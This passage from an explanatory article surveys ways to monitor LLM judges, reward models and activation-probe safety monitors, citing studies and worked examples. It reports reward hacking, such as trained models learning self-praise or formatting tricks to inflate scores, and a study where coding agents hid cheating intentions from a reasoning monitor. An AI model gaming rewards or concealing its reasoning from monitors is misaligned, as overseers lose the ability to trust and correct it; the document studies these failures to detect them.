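| 300 items | 110 | 120 |

(Li's abstract gives the last result as 240 out of 240, but the detailed results include only 120 runs for each window.) The method did better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores more there, so the anchor evidence grew faster. The median delay before the anchor alarm was 205 items on TL;DR and 370 on HelpSteer2.

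A verdict of "none" is weak evidence that the product is healthy. When only the product had got worse, the method detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. When Li repeated the test for other topics and qualities, the method almost never detected a decline in verbosity, complexity or any quality of the maths answers.

### What happens with too few anchors

Using too few anchors can be worse than using none, because the method then gives a confident wrong answer. Li simulated a judge that became stricter by 0.25, with a guard window of 50 items. In runs where only the judge had changed, 200 anchors and a rescoring every five items led to the wrong verdict, "system", in 0 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 of 60 on TL;DR. With 50 anchors and a rescoring every 20 items, the verdict was wrong in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. The change was easy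 to detect, but the product alarm usually sounded long before the anchor alarm.

Rescoring anchors less often can delay detection, even when the anchor set stays the same size. With 200 anchors and the strict prompt, rescoring an anchor every 20 items instead of every five lengthened the median delay from 430 to 830 items on HelpSteer2 and from 202 to 640 on TL;DR.

Monitoring the product more closely makes this problem worse. When the strong judge scored more of the ordinary items, the product alarm reacted faster to real declines, but also to changes in the judge. On HelpSteer2, the share of judge changes wrongly given a "system" verdict rose from 3% with the least sampling to 33% with the most. A team that samples more ordinary items therefore has to rescore anchors more often or use a wider guard window.

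The full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. The anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of this, not counting the cost of the human labels. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the product.

### Judge changes that the average gap can hide

The e-process tracks the average gap, so it can miss a judge whose new errors cancel out. In Li's data, the new Gemini version gave a different correctness score to 30% of the HelpSteer2 answers, but the average moved by only 0.008. The Gemma update that Zhang and Yang studied would also be hard to catch, because the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A team could run another e-process on the squared difference between the judge's score and the human label, which grows whenever the judge moves further from the label in either direction.

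Averaging over topics also hides changes. Suppose an update affects only how the judge grades code, and code makes up a sixth of the anchors. The average gap moves by a sixth of the change. Detection time grows roughly with the inverse square of the shift, so the e-process needs about 36 times as many anchors as it would if every topic changed by the same amount. Running a separate e-process for each of six topics would avoid diluting the change. Each would have only a sixth of the anchors and a threshold six times as high, but detection would take about eight times as many anchors overall, instead of 36. Li pooled the topics because a judge change is likely to affect all of them.

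Li's guarantee also assumes that the baseline is exact. The experiments met this assumption because they replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary between runs, so a baseline from a single run is slightly wrong, and an e-process that runs long enough will flag that error as a change. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces the error.

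### New cases, new standards and leaked anchors

The anchors never change, so they can't show that an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of cases. If customers start asking a shopping chatbot about import tax, and the judge has always graded tax answers inaccurately, the anchor gap won't change. If the judge scores these answers too low, the product alarm may sound, and the verdict will be "system" even if the answers are good. If it scores them too high, no alarm will sound. A "system" verdict therefore rules out only a detectable change in how the judge grades the anchors.

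Human standards can shift while the labels stay the same. The shop in an earlier example decided to let its chatbot mention past purchases. If the team updates the judge's instructions to match, the judge will start to disagree with the old labels, and the anchor alarm may sound even though the judge is now right. If the team forgets, the judge will keep agreeing with labels that are now wrong, and no alarm will sound. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time against the current standard. The team then has to calculate a new baseline, because the previous one measured the gap between the judge and the old labels.

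Anchors can also leak. An engineer might copy some into the judge's prompt as examples, or a provider might train the next version of the model on them. The judge could then match the labels on the anchors without grading anything else better. Li's anchors come from public datasets, so a later model may have been trained on them. To check for a leak, a team can keep a second, similar set that no model has ever received and have the judge score it once. If the judge matches human labels much better on the old anchors than on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

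### Combining fresh labels with cheap scores

To find out how a judge handles the cases that arrive now, a team needs people to label some of them. Labelling a random sample and ignoring the judge would give an unbiased estimate of quality, but a precise one takes many labels. Prediction-powered inference needs fewer because it uses people only to correct the judge's average:

estimated quality = average judge score on all items + average of (human label − judge score) on the labelled sample

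Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, and people score a random 200 of them. In March, the judge's average is 0.80, and people score the sample 0.08 lower than the judge does, so the estimated quality is 0.72. In April, the judge's average falls to 0.74, but people score the sample only 0.02 lower, so the estimate is still 0.72. The judge has become stricter relative to people, and the chatbot is as good as before. If people had still scored the sample 0.08 lower in April, the estimate would have been 0.66, and the chatbot would have got worse.

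The estimate stays unbiased however the judge is biased, because the random sample contains the same kinds of error as the rest of the answers. New cases enter the sample as soon as customers raise them, so the correction includes the judge's errors on import tax.

The number of human labels the judge saves depends on how closely its scores track those labels. Suppose the human labels and the judge's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.15. The estimate then has a standard error of about 0.011, compared with 0.021 for the 200 labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 740 labels. The difference between two monthly estimates has a standard error of about 0.016, so a fall of 0.06 would be hard to explain by chance.

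If a judge's scores correlate only weakly with people's, using them saves almost no human scoring, and adding them at full weight can even make the estimate less precise. Li's product monitor uses prediction-powered inference with a strong judge in place of people. The correlation between the cheap and strong judges' scores was 0.81 for helpfulness but 0.23 for verbosity. With plenty of cheap scores, weighted optimally, each strong-judge score is worth about 1/(1 − ρ²) strong-judge scores used alone, where ρ is the correlation. That is 2.9 for helpfulness and less than 1.1 for verbosity.

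### Choosing which cases people label

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team whose judges check the short texts that explain why a service recommends a title. The team relabels about 300 items a week, sampling separately from texts that it served unchanged, served after revision or dropped. It includes more texts about new titles, where it expects drift first.

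A sample like this finds problems sooner, but its unweighted average can be misleading. Suppose new titles make up 10% of all texts but half of the sample, and the judge scores them 0.20 too high but makes no error on the others. The average error is 0.10 in the sample but only 0.02 in the full stream. The team can correct for this by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, provided it records those chances. Results for each group are also worth examining separately. When Li pooled all topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, even when the strong judge scored 30% of items. Monitoring each topic separately detected the decline in about 70% of runs.

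People also disagree with one another, so a gap between the judge and a single rater isn't necessarily an error. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge*, several people rate the texts, and the team accepts the judge as long as it stays within the range of the raters' disagreement. If the judge moves outside that range, the team retunes it, reviews the new rubric by hand and keeps the old one as a backup. During a large online trial, the judge stayed within the range every week, so the trial didn't show how well the procedure works when a judge drifts.

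That team adds the relabelled texts to the judge's tuning data. This keeps the data current, but the same texts can't later serve as independent anchors. Its reviewers also look for recurring problems that the rubric doesn't cover and revise the labelling guidelines when they find one. A statistical comparison with existing labels would miss these gaps, because the labels follow the same guidelines.

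### Reading anchors and fresh labels together

A change in the correction shows that the gap between the judge and people has changed, but not why. A team with both anchors and fresh labels can narrow down the cause.

| Gap on anchors | Gap on fresh labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The judge is stable, so a change in its average comes from the product or the mix of requests |
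| Changed | Changed | The judge has changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | The judge is failing on new cases, or people's standards have shifted |
| Changed | Unchanged | The judge has changed on cases that are now rare, or it has followed a new standard that the old labels don't reflect |

Both gaps are estimates, so "unchanged" means only that the team has found no change larger than its samples can detect. To separate the two explanations in the third row, the team can ask people to label some of the old anchors again without showing them the original labels. If the new labels differ from the originals by more than raters normally disagree, the standard has shifted. If they match, the judge is probably failing on the new cases.

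## How can a reward model's failure be noticed during training?

Training against a reward model amounts to a search for its mistakes, whereas customers who ask a chatbot new questions aren't looking for ones its judge gets wrong. The trained model keeps whatever changes raise its score, including those the reward model overrates. An anchor set would not reveal this problem, because a fixed reward model gives the same items the same scores throughout training.

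### Why training makes errors more common

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimisation to a shift in the language model's answers during training. The reward model learns from answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like those, and the reward model ranks the new answers less accurately.

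More labels for the early answers would not solve this, because a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly. Training on those answers gives it the approximation that works best for them, and a different approximation would work better for the later answers.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each "answer" is a point on a plane and the true reward is a known function with many peaks. A small neural network learned the reward from points near the starting position, where it ranked pairs of points well. As training moved away from that position, the network's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then declined.

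### The gap between the proxy and a reference

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimising against a smaller reward model, the proxy. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, the gold model's reward rose at first and eventually fell, both when the proxy was used to select the best of several answers and when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

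The quantity to watch is a residual:

gap at step t = average proxy score − average reference score

The proxy's average and the human average must both cover answers that the model writes at step t. Suppose the proxy's average is 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 at three checkpoints, while people rate the same answers 0.60, 0.66 and 0.58. The gap is 0, then 0.04, then 0.22. The training log contains only the proxy's scores, which look like steady progress. A small gap isn't necessarily a reason to stop, since the answers were still improving at the second checkpoint, but by the third they were worse than at the start.

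Measuring the proxy reward model's error requires a reference from outside the training loop. A gold model makes this easy, but if it overrates confident answers as much as the proxy does, the gap between their scores stays near zero while the trained model becomes more and more confident.

### How far choosing the best of K answers can inflate a score

Choosing the highest-scoring of K answers is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much it can inflate the score. Let a panel's average score for answer k be

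Rₖ = qₖ + b + zₖ

where qₖ is the true quality, b is the panel's offset for the prompt, and zₖ is an error that varies between answers and averages zero. The panel overrates the answer it chooses by b plus that answer's error, which can't exceed b plus the largest of the K errors. The remaining task is to limit the expected size of that largest error, M.

The proof assumes that extreme errors are rare. More precisely, there must be a number v such that E[exp(λz)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition, with v equal to their variance. Then, for any positive λ,

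exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ K · exp(λ²v/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because one positive term can't exceed the sum of all K. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[M] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[M] ≤ √(2v log K)

If v is 0.04, a typical error is about 0.2. The limit is 0.47 for 16 answers and 0.67 for 256, so 16 times as many answers raise it by less than half. The limit is fairly close to the actual value when errors are normally distributed, since the largest of 16 independent errors then averages about 0.35.

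The chosen answer isn't always the one with the largest error, because some answers score highly on merit. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit. Failing to pick the best answer loses at most 2√(2v log K) in true quality on average, whatever the offset b.

Averaging several reward models lowers the limit by reducing v, but correlated errors restrict the gain, as they do for judges. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models lowers the limit by about a fifth, and no number of models would lower it by more than 29%.

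Reinforcement learning is harder to bound than a single choice among K answers. The limit also applies to a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, provided the errors still meet the same condition at each step, whatever the earlier results. Afrin and Shihab caution that this condition can fail when the model that writes the answers is being trained. That model can learn to write mostly answers that the panel overrates. The errors then no longer average zero, and a value of v measured before training gives little information about them.

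### Comparing ways to combine five reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested how best to combine five real reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. They then used each rule for combining the scores to pick one answer per problem, and checked that answer against the answer key.

| Rule | Problems with a right answer chosen |
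|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 of 120 |
| CARE, which models shared hidden influences | 11 of 120 |
| Plain mean | 12 of 120 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 13 of 120 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 of 120 |
| Weights based on how the errors vary together | 13 of 120 |

None of the rules was distinguishable from the plain mean, and the three that did better got only one more problem right. About 44 of the 120 problems had at least one right answer among the 32, but every rule selected a wrong answer for most of those problems.

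The panel of all five reward models chose right answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated its chosen answers by 0.107 less, on a scale where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The best single model overrated its choices by 0.104 more than the plain mean did. Only the rule with error-based weights overrated its choices no more than the mean did.

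A panel can therefore reduce the inflation much more than it improves the choice of answer. The same pattern appeared in an earlier test that used a separate reward model as the reference. For one language model, going from one reward model to four cut the inflation from 1.19 to 0.80, while the quality lost by not choosing the best answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. That test included only one panel of four, so results might differ with other reward models.

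### When a high correlation hides poor choices

Before training, teams usually check a reward model by measuring how well its scores match human labels on a large set of examples. This can be misleading because answer quality varies between prompts as well as between answers to the same prompt. Easier prompts get better answers on average, but only differences between answers to the same prompt matter when the reward model is used to choose among them.

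Suppose 80% of the variance in answer quality comes from the prompt and 20% from differences between answers to the same prompt. A reward model predicts the prompt's effect perfectly, but replaces the differences between answers with random noise of equal variance. Its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with true quality, but when it is used to pick the best of four answers to a prompt, it does no better than a random choice.

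*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge that chose among four answers, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. According to Afrin and Shihab, differences between prompts dominated the overall correlation between the judge's scores and the labels, so the correlation badly overstated how useful the judge was for choosing among answers.

Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, compare each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model's accuracy on labelled examples may not match how well it selects answers or works in reinforcement learning. They recommend testing it on the task it will perform. For example, a team that plans to use it to choose among 16 answers can measure how much better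 its choices are than random ones.

### What disagreement between reward models can warn of

Disagreement among reward models might reveal that training has begun to exploit one of them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tried to use this disagreement by taking the lowest score or by penalising answers on which the models disagreed. They also tried averaging the scores.

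Suppose three reward models each give one answer a score of 6. A second answer contains a trick that inflates only the first model's score, and it receives 9, 5 and 4. Both answers have a mean of 6, but the second has a minimum of 4, so a training process that uses the minimum would favour the first answer. If the trick inflates all three scores to 9, neither the minimum nor the penalty removes any of the inflation.

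Afrin and Shihab report that Coste and colleagues substantially reduced overoptimisation with such cautious rules, particularly when the training labels were noisy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models which did about equally well on familiar answers could give very different scores once training had moved to unfamiliar ones. Growing disagreement between reward models can therefore indicate that the trained model is producing answers they can't score reliably.

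Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from panels of reward models that were pretrained separately than from panels whose models shared a pretrained base and differed only in later training. Even the separately pretrained models had some failures in common, which the model being trained could still exploit.

Disagreement between reward models has been less useful for finding the errors that most need attention. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement to choose which examples people should label. This did no better than choosing examples at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models were too similar because they all came from the same language model.

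Newer evidence hasn't strengthened the case for relying on disagreement. In Afrin and Shihab's five-model comparison, penalizing disagreement got one more problem right than taking the plain mean, but it inflated scores more. They also trained a model directly on preferences between answers to prompts on which judges disagreed, but three training runs were too few to show a benefit or rule one out. A sudden rise in disagreement is worth investigating, but steady agreement doesn't show that training is going well.

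### Other warning signs in the training run

Teams also track how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the same text. Training often includes a penalty that keeps it small:

training reward = reward model's score − β × divergence

The penalty limits large changes in the model's writing, but a harmful habit may require only a small one. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers end with a sentence praising the answer, and after training all of them do. If nothing else has changed, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. With a β of 0.05, Ackermann and colleagues' default, the penalty is 0.23. If the reward model gives the sentence more than 0.23 extra points, the added reward outweighs the penalty.

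*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward hacking, the practice of gaining reward in ways that defeat its purpose, makes the same criticism. The divergence combines every change in the text into one number, so it can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. Some of the alternatives the survey describes measure activity inside the model. In one study, the size of the activations in the trained model's last layer dropped sharply as hacking began, apparently because the model had started to follow a high-scoring template regardless of the user's request.

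Evaluator stress tests measure how a reward model's score responds to controlled changes in answers from a training checkpoint. Akter, Shihab and Sharma developed them in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2026*). The tests make two kinds of change. One alters the presentation but keeps the content, and the other damages the content. If the score responds strongly to the presentation and weakly to the content, recent gains in reward may not reflect better answers.

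Suppose that early in training, removing the headings and bullet points from an answer lowers its score by 0.1, and deleting its main argument lowers it by 0.8. Later, the same changes lower the scores of new answers by 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. If the average score has risen by half a point in the meantime, formatting is the likely cause. Consistency tests like these work on any judge, but repeating them throughout training shows whether the trained model is relying more on a known weakness in the reward model.

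Like other consistency tests, these tests catch only the weaknesses that someone thinks to test for. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list them as suited to surface features such as formatting and length. A test that removes bullet points, for example, won't reveal that a model has learned to invent convincing references.

Any warning sign becomes less reliable if developers add it to the reward. The survey describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to check the written reasoning of coding agents for cheating. The monitor worked well at first, but when its verdict became part of the training signal, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning and continued to cheat.

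### Finding when reward hacking begins

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need training runs in which they know when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by giving an LLM judge a known bias. The judge scores answers against a written rubric, and a second judge looks for one irrelevant feature:

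training reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on instruction following and on health questions, with one feature per run. Six of the eight runs led to hacking, in which the training reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

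They dated the onset to the first step at which two signals had both passed their thresholds: the gap between training reward and rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result, with the earliest and latest as a range.

Reward hacking could leave the model worse than before training. Training on instruction following raised the model's score on a test of that skill from 31.7 to 33.3 when the reward had no added bias, but lowered it to 23.7 when the reward included a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, above both the original model (10.3) and the one trained without the bias (8.5). The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to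 some of the same patterns. A team that relied on this benchmark as its outside check would have missed the drop in instruction following.

The Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model that investigates the training log. It receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that the model being trained may have learned, writes code to count how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the training step at which it became established. The table compares the best version of RHDA with a simpler monitor that examines the trained model's reasoning one step at a time.

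| Task and feature | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, specific words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, specific words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

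RHDA's errors total 120 steps. Of these, 82 come from the run with the format bonus, where the hacking developed gradually and the estimate was still within the range. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, also found hacking in every run, but its total error was between 198 and 420 steps, depending on the language model it used. Letting the step-by-step monitor see the scores didn't help. A single answer that ends with a blessing may just look polite, and only a comparison across steps shows that nearly every answer now ends with one.

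All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. Each run also had only one artificial bias, which the judge rewarded by a fixed amount. Real judges have many overlapping biases, and a shortcut may be harder to spot when several develop together. The reference rubric score also came from an LLM, so exploiting any bias that LLM already had would not count as hacking.

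The runs also suggest why some shortcuts appear sooner than others. Wang and colleagues measured whether each feature was more common in good or poor answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and hacking began after step 450 on both tasks. Specific words and blessing phrases were about equally common in good and poor answers, and hacking began by step 116. A feature that often appears in good answers spreads as those answers become more common, so the model soon has many chances to earn the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but they indicate that a team should start checking early.

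### Correcting the reward model during training

After detecting a failure, a team can stop and return to an earlier checkpoint. It can also update the reward model so that training can continue. The most direct way is to have people compare the trained model's latest answers and train the reward model on those comparisons, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues propose reusing the original comparisons and giving more weight to the ones that resemble what the model writes now. The weight for a pair of answers a and a′ is

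w = [π_now(a) · π_now(a′)] / [π_start(a) · π_start(a′)]

where π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model would write each answer. With enough data, this gives the reward model that best fits the current answers. But the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, so it offers least when the model has moved far from its starting point. If the original data contain no example of a new trick, reweighting can't supply one.

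The corrected method retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and measured the divergence penalty from the latest retraining point instead of from the original model. A gold reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. After two rounds of retraining, the corrected method won more comparisons with reference answers than standard reinforcement learning in all six combinations of model and task, by 3 to 28 percentage points. For summaries by a model with one billion parameters, the win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.6% over three runs.

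The evidence that the reweighting caused the improvement is weaker. In a single-run comparison, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, changing only the penalty raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without any correction to the reward model. The reweighting was also very weak. Each weight was raised to the power of 0.001 to keep the estimates stable, so a pair that had become a million times more likely got only about 1.4% more weight. Exponents up to 30 times as large gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no consistent trend.

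*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step. R2M passes the last-layer activations of the model being trained to the reward model and retrains only the small components that turn them into a score. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one, and no person or outside model checks whether that is right.

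A reward model that learns from its own scores could become more confident in its errors. When Huang and colleagues retrained the scoring component in this way without the activations, the win rate for summaries fell to 66.9%, from 75.3% with a fixed reward model. With the activations, it rose to 81.6%. In conversation, R2M raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the answers became about 8% shorter, so the gain didn't come from padding. Replacing the activations with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, which suggests that the activations carry useful information.

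R2M also made the reward model more accurate on held-out preference pairs, from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. But those pairs contain stored answers, and overoptimisation would appear in the trained model's latest answers. Huang and colleagues also report that R2M gives higher rewards and lets the model move further from its starting point, which they interpret as more effective training. Overoptimisation would also produce both results. The win rates are better evidence of improvement, although a judge that shared the reward model's preferences could inflate them.

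Neither method adds new human judgements of what the model has learned to write. A team that can collect such judgements at each stage could use some to retrain the reward model, but it would need to keep the rest out of training to measure whether the gap between the reward model's scores and human ratings has closed.

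## How can a safety monitor be tested while it is in use?

A reward model scores every answer during training, so its failures affect thousands of scores, whereas a monitor in a deployed system looks for rare events. Suppose a coding agent takes 100,000 actions a month, ten of them unsafe, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. The team sees about 1,009 flags if the monitor also catches nine of the ten unsafe actions, and about 1,000 if it has stopped recognising unsafe actions altogether. Chance alone can easily change the monthly total by more than this difference of nine.

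Labelling a random sample of actions doesn't help much, because unsafe actions are rare. People who checked 1,000 actions would most likely find no unsafe ones, so they would learn nothing about how often the monitor misses them. Teams therefore have to test monitors on cases whose correct verdict they already know, either stored examples or faults they plant themselves.

### Monitors that read a model's activations

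As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. The simplest kind of activation probe combines them into a score

s = w · h + b

where h is a list of activations from one layer, w a list of weights and b an offset. Developers fit w and b to labelled examples, so that harmful prompts, for instance, tend to score higher than harmless ones. The probe flags a prompt when s reaches a threshold T. It costs far less to run than a second language model, and it has access to information that the watched model hasn't put into words.

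A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one model. Developers often compress or fine-tune a model after deploying it, and an unchanged probe then reads activations it was never fitted to. Monitors that read only text don't depend on a model's internals in this way.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well probes work after the model they monitor is updated. The study covers two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of probe. Three detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, respectively. The fourth, the refusal probe, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan trained five versions of each probe at each of six layers, applied up to 12 updates to each model and measured the unchanged probes' AUC again. Three of the updates were compression methods available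 only for Qwen, so the study ran 2,520 of the 2,880 planned tests.

### Which updates damage a probe

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm, but fine-tuning often did a lot. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights that developers can keep separate or merge into the model.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
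|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Merging the extra weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning itself and not from how developers run the fine-tuned model. The 2,520 tests are weaker evidence than 2,520 independent tests would be, because they come from only two models and four probes, and many differ only in the sample used to train the probe.

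The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. One of the fine-tuning datasets taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations that the personal information probe relied on. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the related probe. The refusal probe stayed fairly stable even though some updates trained the models to refuse unsafe requests.

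A team with many probes may not have time to test them all after every update, so Duan trained a program to predict how much an update would damage each probe. The program used information available beforehand, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For kinds of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC. The best simple rule, which predicts the average change in similar past tests, reached 0.58. The advantage almost disappeared for a new model (0.67 against 0.64), but the study had only two models, so the program had just one to learn from. Such predictions can help a team decide which probes to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

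### Repairing a probe without new labels

Fine-tuning usually moved the information that a probe needs without destroying it. Across 42 tests, new probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. But training a new probe requires labelled examples that suit the updated model.

Duan's cheaper repair keeps the old probe and translates the new activations for it. The team runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix A that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The probe then calculates

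s = w · (A h_new) + b

The prompts don't need labels, because the old model's activations show what each translation should produce. The team needs to have kept the old model or its activations.

Duan tested this on 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as repair, which is a lenient standard, but the probes usually recovered much more. For example, the privacy probe had lost between 0.13 and 0.15, and realignment returned its AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Fitting A to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

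### How a probe can rank well and still flag the wrong number

Duan's tests for damage and repair both use AUC, which measures only whether harmful prompts tend to score higher than harmless ones. AUC doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, so it can't show how many prompts the probe will flag.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed around 0 for harmless prompts and around 3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The team sets the threshold at 2.33 so that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts. An update then adds the same amount to every score.

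| Change in every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

Each shift changes every prompt's score by the same amount, so it can't change the AUC. In the second row, reviewers get 15 times as many false alarms. In the third, the probe misses most harmful prompts, but a team that doesn't know this may mistake the drop in false alarms for an improvement.

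Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both patterns in real models. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models with up to nine billion parameters and repeated two on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. In each test, they trained a probe on the older model to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model.

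Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version increased the share of harmless prompts flagged the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.0058. Between two releases of the Mistral chat model, the share of harmless prompts flagged fell to about an eighteenth, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had become unreliable.

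How often this happens is less certain. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first group, which mostly replaced a base model with its chat version. In the second group, it at least doubled in two of nine tests and at least halved in one. Shire and Kim chose the second group, but not the first, by a rule they had fixed in advance. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results. The second group includes four upgrades from one released chat model to the next, the kind a company is most likely to make. One of these more than doubled the false-alarm rate, one more than halved it, and two had little effect.

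Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the base Mistral model themselves. On a logarithmic scale, training on safety data moved the false-alarm rate five to seven times as far from its target as training on general instructions did. The error was largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 or 400, so a short fine-tune isn't necessarily safe. They trained only one model on each dataset, so another run might give different figures.

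Changes in AUC still matter. The median fall in AUC in Duan's LoRA tests was about four times as large as in Shire and Kim's. The two studies used different models, data and training, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the gap. A team has to check both the ranking and the threshold after an update.

### Resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts

After a model update, a team can check whether the false-alarm rate has shifted by running the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold through the updated model and counting how many the unchanged probe flags. These prompts form an anchor set of only harmless items, and they need no new labels.

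Shire and Kim tested the count of flagged prompts on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It detected 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUC criteria detected 2%. The count also gave a needless warning in 11% of the other cases. It can be wrong because few prompts score near the threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about ten exceed the threshold, so a single prompt changes the measured rate by about a tenth of its value. A sharp fall in false alarms deserves as much attention as a rise, since the probe may also be missing more harmful prompts.

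If the rate has moved, the team can choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the same prompts. In the first group of tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target. Changing the threshold doesn't restore the earlier detection rate, however. After the largest of the Mistral changes, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

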